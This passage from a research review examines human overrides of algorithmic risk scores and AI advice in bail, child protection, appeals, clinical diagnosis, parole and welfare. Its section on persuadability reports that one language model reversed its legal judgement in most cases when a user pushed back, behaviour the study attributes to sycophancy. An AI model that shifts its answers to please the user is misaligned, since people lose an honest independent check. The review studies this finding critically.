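Angelova and colleagues found that nine in ten judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The Dane County study made a different comparison, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed and tested whether the judge or the algorithm made better choices about whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations unchanged, including Dane County's policy on how much risk called for cash bail. The PSA might have done much better if it had recommended cash bail for the riskiest 25% of defendants, the same share the judge chose.

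The mid-Atlantic study compared release with detention and used a combined measure of misconduct, whereas the Dane County study compared two kinds of bond and looked at each type of misconduct separately.

The Dane County trial had only one judge, who may have been like the few mid-Atlantic judges who beat the algorithm. That judge may also have had more information, since lawyers could supply facts at the hearing, while the mid-Atlantic judges relied mostly on a written report.

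Another court therefore cannot use either study to decide whether its judges should be free to override recommendations. It would need to know whether its judges pick the wrong people or its policy sets the wrong cut-off, because restricting overrides would help with the first problem and make the second worse.

### Child protection in Colorado

Advice did more good in a trial with social workers. Grimon and Mills studied a large Colorado county where teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams investigate about 30% of reports. A child may be hurt if the team doesn't investigate, but an investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family that has done nothing wrong. If the team doesn't investigate, the family often never learns that someone reported them.

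Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly divided households into two groups. For one group, after a worker had read the new allegation aloud, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score reflected the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. That chance was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The software had an AUC of 0.76, somewhat better than most bail tools.

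The score came with no recommendation. It summarised past records, nearly all of which the workers could look up themselves, and did not take the new allegation into account. Trainers used examples to explain why the score could not decide a case. A child with no history at the agency would tend to get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A child with a long history would probably get a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new report does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

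Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. They did not investigate more families than before, or investigate high-scoring children more often, but the children seem to have been safer.

Grimon and Mills matched 4,681 children to statewide hospital records. Their index of harm combined six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries and avoidable emergencies. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a change that large just under 5% of the time. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, although chance alone would produce a change that large about 7% of the time.

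If the number of investigations stayed the same, the benefit probably came from choosing different families to investigate. Two findings support this. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen the score, which suggests that teams recognised safe cases better with it. Investigators, who did not see the score themselves, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen it, compared with 6% when the team had not.

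The teams' notes give some idea of how this happened. Workers who had the score more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new or old. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded some uncertainty.

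The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Among children with below-average scores, teams without access to the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. The gap largely disappeared among teams with access. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had about two dozen children.

The main result is encouraging but tentative. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not how to combine them. They detected no change in later reports to the agency or in foster placements, though the trial was too small to rule out a change in placements. One of the score's designers also helps lead the wider research programme that includes the trial.

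Letting the score decide alone was not legally or practically possible, so Grimon and Mills simulated it. They conclude that workers with the score would probably do better than the score alone, for both child safety and fairness. That is plausible, because the score ignores the current allegation, which is the main reason to investigate. The simulation is weaker evidence about a system that could read the allegation.

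In a second trial, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a risk score next to the usual case records. Foster placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk, and later referrals for maltreatment fell. Decisions moved toward the algorithm's ranking, unlike in the Colorado trial. Fewer referrals are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries, since a child in foster care may attract fewer reports simply because they have left home.

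The Colorado trial also suggests why advice helped there and not in Dane County. The Colorado workers had only a few minutes to go through a long, disorganised history, and the software summarised it without recommending a decision. In Dane County, the PSA restated a short criminal record for the judge and added a recommendation that was often too harsh.

### A second opinion from a language model

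Unlike a points score, a language model can read the allegation, the police account and the lawyers' arguments. Its disagreement with a judge could therefore be much more informative, but only if it reasons well about what it reads.

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta, the few facts that the PSA's points score uses for each Dane County defendant and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices were harsher than the judge's, with more unnecessary cash bail and more errors overall. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it saw neither the police account nor anything the lawyers said, so this result is a poor guide to what a current model could do with the whole file.

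*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o much more to read, using an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In the appeal, which was based on a real war crimes case, a trial court had convicted a military commander of helping an army that committed atrocities. The judges had received different versions, in which the defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or mocked the tribunal, and the precedent either supported the conviction or pointed to reversal. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

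| Share upholding the conviction | Federal judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant | 56% | 90% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 93% | 84% |
| Precedent supports conviction | 65% | 98% |
| Precedent points to reversal | 86% | 76% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, although his attitude should not have mattered legally. GPT-4o showed no significant sympathy effect and was more likely than the judges to follow the precedent. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported the sympathetic defendant's conviction, which GPT-4o upheld every time and only 40% of the judges upheld.

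However, GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent pointed to reversal, and Posner and Saran suspect that it was biased toward affirming. The judges, oddly, upheld the conviction more often when the precedent was against it, though with only 31 judges, that could be chance.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A contrary opinion focused on the precedent could help a judge in such a case notice an influence that their reasons left out.

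Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge, because law students who took the same test decided in much the same way, and few people think students would judge better than professionals. This argument is not conclusive, because students could be worse judges overall and still be right to ignore a defendant's remorse when the appeal depends on a point of law. Posner and Saran also argue that judges sometimes depart from the rules to avoid a bad result, and that no objective standard can show whose decisions in the experiment were better. But a defendant who lost because he annoyed the judge could reasonably object to that defence of judges.

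In repeat tests, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout decided more like the students than like the judges, while GPT-4.1 did not. But Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as did GPT-4.1 on one setting, so sympathy did affect some models' decisions.

### How easily models change their minds

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether language models can listen to both sides, as a judge must, without simply siding with the better lawyer. They took 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed, and had four AI models write arguments for each side. Then 20 model set-ups read the facts and two opposing arguments and picked a winner.

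The set-ups used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek 3.1, two sizes of Qwen3, and two small Mistral models. Each model had one version that reasoned more before answering and one that reasoned less.

Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so it should have won half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference. The stronger advocate won 58% to about 70% of the time, depending on which model judged. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to just over 90% of the time. A court should want some of this effect, since a good argument can reveal something the other side missed. The main experiment did not include human judges, so it cannot show whether models are swayed more than people are.

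The effect of argument order is harder to justify. When Suttle and Lillis swapped which side came first, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. The rate was highest for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, between 14% and 18% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had replaced Gemini 3 Pro by then. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11% may not reflect order at all, because its answers varied about as much when it saw no arguments.

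Another test, by Suttle and Lillis, more closely resembles a judge arguing with a chatbot. They first asked each model to decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given this argument in a fresh conversation, its answer differed from the original in 11% to 18% of cases. When the argument came as a reply to its original answer, it changed that answer in 55% to 66% of cases. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 11% or fewer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training models to be helpful.

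Companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently. But if a model changes its advice this easily, a judge who objects and then sees it agree has learned very little about who was right. A better check would be to start a new conversation and give the model both sides' arguments in each order.

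## Experiments with clinicians who could reject AI advice

Medical experiments avoid the main problem with court records because the researchers usually know the right answer. They can show a doctor a scan whose diagnosis is settled, put a wrong suggestion beside it, and see what the doctor does. Knowing the answer lets them measure how well doctors reject wrong advice and how well they accept right advice that contradicts their own opinion. Anyone with the final say needs both abilities, and a doctor who always defers or ignores every suggestion has only one of them.

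### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Every scan came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

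Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of scans when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81% to 25%, and very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. The radiologists got about a fifth of the scans wrong even when the suggestion was right, so they did not simply copy the suggestions.

These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, not with no advice, so some of the radiologists might have made the same mistakes alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often doctors make the same mistakes without seeing the advice. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients run by GPT-4o. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested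 diagnoses, but the doctor could see them only in a randomly chosen subset.

When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who could not. Seeing the suggestion therefore seems to account for only about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and even that difference could be due to chance. Counting every match with a wrong suggestion as automation bias, as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* does for trainees reading breast scans, may attribute to the software mistakes that people would have made anyway.

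The assistant still helped overall. Doctors who saw it included the correct diagnosis among their three answers in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% for doctors who did not, though the unaided doctors could not look anything up. One author works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and in some scans the software had marked a harmless feature as one. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. These are too few readings to show that wrong AI advice doesn't affect experts, and it did affect the experts in the mammography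 experiment. The task may also matter, since a reader can recheck one marked spot on an artery, while a BI-RADS category sums up a whole scan.

### A heart-sound classifier that breaks down

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when software that has worked well develops a fault. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students each listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from a classifier. Beforehand, they read that the classifier had been 96% accurate in validation.

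The researchers had in fact chosen the classifier's answers. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. The classifier was wrong on all of the last ten, and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected 58% of its wrong answers. They were much more accurate than the classifier after it began to fail, but less accurate than participants who judged the same recordings before seeing its answer. In the first ten recordings, when the classifier was right 90% of the time, they would have done better by always following its answer.

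Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the classifier had got worse, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants lost confidence in their own judgment sooner than they lost trust in the classifier, although their unaided accuracy had not clearly fallen.

Deferring to the classifier can be sensible. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, believes that the classifier is right 96% of the time, and thinks the two make their mistakes independently. She should expect to disagree with it in 27% of cases: 24% in which it is right and 3% in which she is. When they disagree, she should therefore think the classifier is eight times as likely to be right as she is.

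The fault shows in how often she disagrees with the classifier. If the classifier is always wrong, she will disagree with it in 75% of cases instead of 27%. To notice this, she would have to count her disagreements across patients. Few doctors do this, but a hospital's computer could do it easily. Schlicker and colleagues similarly propose that hospitals and developers share responsibility for detecting faults, because they can follow a system's results across many patients.

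### Forming a view first

A popular remedy for automation bias, making clinicians commit to an answer before they see the advice, did not help in the heart-sound experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes well-judged reliance as a similar sequence, in which the clinician forms hypotheses, then consults the system and checks any disagreement. Half of the participants in the experiment answered first. Over the whole experiment they performed about as well as those who saw the classifier's answer at the start, but in the last ten recordings they got 52% right, compared with 65% for the other group.

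Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group, the result is weak evidence that answering first does harm, and there is no sign of a benefit. People who answer first and then repeatedly see a supposedly excellent system contradict them may conclude that they are bad at the task.

A larger trial also found no advantage in having doctors answer before they saw the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025, *From Tool to Teammate*) gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis of a case with theirs. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% and doctors who answered first scored 82%, a gap that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw it first scored about 9 points higher.

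The trial also exposed a flaw in how the model gave its second opinion. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before looking at those answers, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis drew on them. A doctor could then see her own idea repeated and mistake it for independent agreement. Withholding the doctor's answers until the model has given its own would fix this.

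Writing down an answer first may still be worthwhile for other reasons. It leaves a record of who was right when doctor and software disagreed, which a hospital needs to learn whether overrides help patients. Schlicker and colleagues add that it may preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes longer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors began using AI routinely, and the share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, then fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but if the skill fades, so does the doctor's ability to reject bad advice. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, fear that automating easy cases will make this worse, because clinicians would lose everyday practice and be left with only the hardest cases.

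### Ignoring right advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that doctors leave good advice unused. In late 2023, fifty American doctors worked through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

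Many of the doctors may never have seen the correct answers, so this result does not prove that they rejected them. They typed their own questions, whereas the researchers gave the model each full case with a carefully developed prompt. Everett and colleagues later used the same cases and had doctors paste in the whole text. Those doctors scored close to the model alone, so much of the earlier gap may have come from how doctors used the chatbot.

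In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues removed that uncertainty by showing everyone in the AI group the same prepared GPT-5 suggestions. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could list up to three diagnoses for each difficult case. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw the suggestions and could revise their list.

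| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | about 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The nephrology figures show how often the correct diagnosis was on the list, while the others are scores for reasoning, so figures can be compared only within a row.

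In 178 cases, the doctor's first list lacked the correct diagnosis and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these lists and left 93 wrong, although they could name three diagnoses and so could often have added GPT-5's without dropping their favourite.

Only one of 69 correct lists became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. But 69 is about the number of all correct first lists in the AI group, so it probably includes many cases where GPT-5 was also right. The rate of harm among doctors who saw bad advice could therefore be higher than one in 69.

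Before seeing any advice, doctors in the AI group included the correct diagnosis in their first lists 25% of the time, compared with 37% in the group that never got advice. The AI group had somewhat less experience, and chance may have played a part. But these doctors also knew that help was coming and may have tried less hard, as the model by Athey and colleagues predicts. If so, making clinicians answer first does not guarantee that they will think the case through.

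An earlier experiment with radiologists helps explain why good advice goes unused. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own reading, and treated the two as independent even when both rested on the same features of the image. Showing them the predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses, but giving them more information about the patient did. Agarwal et al. concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them share it.

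### Whether explanations help

If doctors ignore right advice because they cannot tell it from wrong advice, seeing the reasons should help them follow the right advice and reject the wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument leading to one diagnosis.

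Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were right about 12 percentage points more often than those working alone. The other two formats produced no clear gain. When GPT-4 was wrong, the ranked list misled radiologists most often. They gave its top diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time, whereas those who saw the step-by-step argument followed wrong advice about 30% of the time.

The step-by-step argument and the single diagnosis misled radiologists at about the same rate, between 25% and 31%, so the detailed argument did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. Part of its advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the top of the ranked list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step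 argument no longer had a significant benefit. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where support mattered most, so it does not show that the argument was useless.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors first saw a model's diagnosis of a blood disease and later its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect of misleading diagnoses on their answers either, though the estimates are very imprecise. A fluent argument can be as persuasive for a wrong answer as for a right one, and a doctor who doesn't know enough to make the diagnosis may not know enough to find the flaw in the argument.

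### The price of the final say in these trials

An August 2026 article in Medical Economics warns that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make results worse than those of AI alone. It cites an analysis of 106 experiments of people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. In the nephrology trial, doctors with GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis in about 20 more cases per 100 than doctors without it, and in about 20 fewer than GPT-5 alone. The first result is good news for a hospital that will not let software decide, and the second is an estimate of how many correct diagnoses that policy would miss in cases of this kind.

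The pattern is common but not universal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, combined trials of clinicians and language models and found that the pair did not always beat the model alone, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that models can outperform doctors who have access to the same models, but adds that tests of reasoning, like licensing examinations, cover only part of what doctors do. The tests leave out gathering information, for example, because someone has already examined the patient, asked the useful questions and decided which facts belong in the written case.

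Doctors may also use AI advice better when deciding on treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 American doctors answered questions about what to do for a patient, and those who could use GPT-4 scored higher than those who had only their usual sources. Many such questions have no single right answer, so experts had to agree on how to score them.

### The Swedish screening trial

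In most of these experiments, doctors received AI advice about every case and otherwise worked as usual. The MASAI trial in Sweden, however, changed how many radiologists read each mammogram. Normally two radiologists read every one. In the trial's AI group, software scored each scan for risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided which women to recall.

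The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, and *Augmentation or erosion?* reports them alongside the trial's earlier analyses. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and had 44% fewer scans to read. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI.

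Sensitivity depends on how many cancers screening missed. The trial measured this by counting *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screen and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. With these included, the AI group had about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, of which screening caught 6.4.

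The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret because screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screens. Some of the additional cancers might have surfaced after the follow-up ended. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them exposed her to unnecessary treatment. The trial did not measure this *overdiagnosis* or deaths from breast cancer. However, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that had grown large or spread (38 compared with 48).

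The trial is good evidence that radiologists can keep the final decision while software determines how much human attention each scan gets. It cannot show how much their power to reject the software's advice contributed to the results, because the software did not decide alone in any group. Sorting scans may also affect how people read them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists who know a batch contains more cancers than usual may change their threshold for suspicion without realising it.

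Computer assistance has also worked well in colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it. Doctors can check a mark in seconds by inspecting the spot. The review concludes that AI helps with detection but not with open-ended diagnosis. However, its conclusion about diagnosis relies only on the trial by Goh and colleagues, and the nephrology trial, published four months before the review, suggests that AI can help with diagnosis.

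### Clinicians as guarantors of safety

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., The BMJ, 2026) argues that health systems expect too much of the doctor's final say. In its opening example, an endocrinologist judges a lump on a thyroid scan to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and taking the blame if the tool was right. McLaughlin and Spiess describe the same pressure on judges.

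The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon objects that this makes busy clinicians the "final guarantors" of systems they did not build and cannot inspect, and shifts responsibility for safety away from developers. A Lancet viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), makes a similar complaint, calling such oversight "symbolic rather than substantive".

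The heart-sound experiment supports this argument on one important point. If a guarantor must notice when a system has failed, most participants could not do the job, even in a quiet room with unlimited replays of each recording. But when the classifier performed worst, they still rejected 58% of its errors, which would have stood if it had decided alone. These results support adding other safeguards rather than removing the doctor.

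One reply is that clinicians need better training in reading AI output critically, which the British GP Tim Cooper calls the missing safeguard in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026). Cooper is a clinical director at Heidi, which sells software that drafts doctors' notes, and a vendor has an interest in a remedy that its customers must carry out.

Trials in Pakistan give this reply mixed support. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of training in how to use such models. Half of them received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors in three of six cases. The errors misled these doctors even though they were free to ignore the model. AI-Rx concludes that training does not prevent automation bias. The trial shows that training does not eliminate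 the bias, but it cannot show whether training reduces it, because it had no untrained group.

In a related trial of 58 doctors, those with GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning and those with conventional resources scored 43%, according to the Pakistani university LUMS. Bentegeac and colleagues attribute some of this unusually large gain to a course in using AI. But the trial compared doctors with and without the model, so it cannot separate the effect of the course from that of the model.

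Others would change the doctor's working conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets four conditions for effective oversight: clinicians must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. Many clinics fail to meet these sensible requirements. But participants in the heart-sound experiment had time, could reject any answer, and knew how the classifier had performed in validation, yet that knowledge was out of date and nothing in the experiment corrected it.

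The most successful workflow changes so far have mostly helped doctors use correct advice. Pasting in the whole case brought doctors' scores close to GPT-4's, and doctors in the Swedish arrangement found more cancers with less reading. None of these trials showed how to make individual clinicians good at noticing when a system is failing. Rather than rely on them for this, a hospital would do better to track how often clinicians and software disagree, check a sample of cases against later diagnoses, and tell clinicians when the results change.

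### From wrong answers to harmed patients

These experiments don't directly show how many patients would be harmed, because that depends partly on how often the software is wrong, and researchers set that rate themselves. Suppose doctors accept half of all wrong suggestions. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the main part of the mammography experiment, 150 patients in every 1,000 get a wrong decision as a result. If 2% are wrong, 10 do. Doctors might also accept a different share of wrong suggestions when errors are that rare, because they could become less watchful or know the tool well enough to recognise its typical mistakes.

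Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Researchers can attach a wrong answer to an easy scan, whereas real software may fail on scans that doctors find hard too. Real patients go through further checks, which may catch the mistake. Accuracy scores give the same weight to a needless biopsy and a delayed cancer diagnosis.

Simulations also leave out much of the private information that justifies giving humans the final say. The participants who listened to heartbeats could not examine the patient or check blood pressure, and the doctors in the nephrology trial had no one to question. This may make doctors look worse than they are in a clinic. On the other hand, they worked without interruptions or a full waiting room, which may make them look better.

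Evidence from ordinary care is harder to find. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs or drugs that prevent clots. Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding. The study included only wrong labels, so it could not count patients whose doctors rejected a correct one.

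## Overrides in welfare, policing and health systems in use

Software in use sometimes accidentally gives the kind of wrong advice that researchers plant in experiments. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing its child-abuse hotline workers a computed risk score for most calls. The county later discovered that a fault had made some of the displayed scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether workers had followed the wrong scores as readily as the right ones.

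### Child-abuse calls in Allegheny County

The worker who takes a call decides whether the agency should investigate the family. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses hundreds of facts from county records, such as earlier reports and criminal history, into a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimates the chance that the agency will later remove each child from home, and the other estimates the chance of a further report. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case.

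Workers may go against the score, but in some cases they need a supervisor's approval. If the removal model gives any child a score of 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker can't drop it without that approval.

The fault arose mainly because database queries returned zeros in place of real values, so facts on file could count as absent. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. When De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores, they found that workers had been less likely to follow a wrong one, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers could not see the correct score, but they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records themselves.

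The study is some of the best evidence from a working system that people can tell good advice from bad. Overrides moved decisions closer to what the tool would have advised without the fault. This does not show that children were safer, because a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. The study also covers the tool's early years, when hotline staff had recent experience of deciding without it.

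Later studies examined how workers' discretion affected racial disparities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, repeated an earlier analysis on updated county data and again found that the tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the workers did. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in which calls workers sent for investigation, which cases the agency opened and which children it removed from home.

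These findings are compatible, because workers with the tool may treat families more equally than either the tool alone or workers without it. The results of Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial were in the same direction. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities. Two of the three researchers who reported the more favourable result, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also led the tool's development.

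### Parole officers in Georgia

In Georgia, a person leaving prison on parole gets a risk score from 1 to 10 and a recommended level of supervision: standard for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 and 10. The level determines how often the person must report, and whether in person or by telephone. A parole officer may choose a different level.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores fell next to a boundary between levels. Of these 8,352 people, officers supervised 1,254 more strictly than the tool recommended and 941 more leniently, an override rate of about 26%. Powell works for the state department that runs parole supervision and supplied the data.

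Within three years, police had arrested 62% of the parolees whose officers followed the recommendation, 55% of those supervised more strictly than recommended and 63% of those supervised more leniently. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that stricter overrides cut the rearrest rate by 5 to 8 percentage points, while lenient ones made no clear difference. They conclude that officers know things the score doesn't capture.

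The evidence for the benefit of stricter overrides is weaker than it looks, because the analysis compares parolees whose recommendations were overridden with those whose recommendations were not. Assamidanov and Powell say that parolees were assigned to officers at random, but the officers did not choose at random whose recommendations to override. The parolees under stricter supervision had more violent records, so Assamidanov and Powell expected them to reoffend more and think the true benefit may be larger than their estimate. But these parolees were also older and had fewer arrests for drug and property offences, which usually goes with a lower chance of rearrest. Officers may have picked the people whose next crime would be worst rather than those most likely to commit one. Comparing the parolees of strict and lenient officers, as the bail studies do with judges, would have been a better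 test.

Lenient overrides had more reassuring results. The parolees who received them had slightly longer arrest records than the rest, yet were rearrested at about the same rate. With the fullest adjustments, the data are consistent with a rearrest rate between about 3 percentage points lower and 1 point higher. If that is right, officers spared several hundred people closer supervision with little or no harm to public safety.

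The study does not count the burden that stricter supervision places on parolees, and that burden fell unevenly. Black people made up 65% of the parolees whom officers supervised more strictly than recommended, compared with 57% of those whose officers followed the recommendation.

### Rare overrides in Poland and Spain

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile qualified for very little. Clerks could change a person's profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to government figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group. Panoptykon attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, not a statute,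 set out what personal data the profiling used. The government ended the scheme the following year.

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate how much danger a woman faces from a partner or former partner she has reported for violence. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software assigns a risk level, and the level determines how much police protection she gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. In 2022, an outside audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases.

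The Polish scheme looks like nominal oversight, especially given Panoptykon's explanation for why clerks rarely intervened. The Spanish figure is harder to interpret because officers could not lower a risk level they thought was too high, so leaving it unchanged does not show that they agreed with it. Later attacks are not a simple test of the levels either, because a woman rated at high risk may escape harm thanks to the protection she received as a result.

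### What an override rate leaves out

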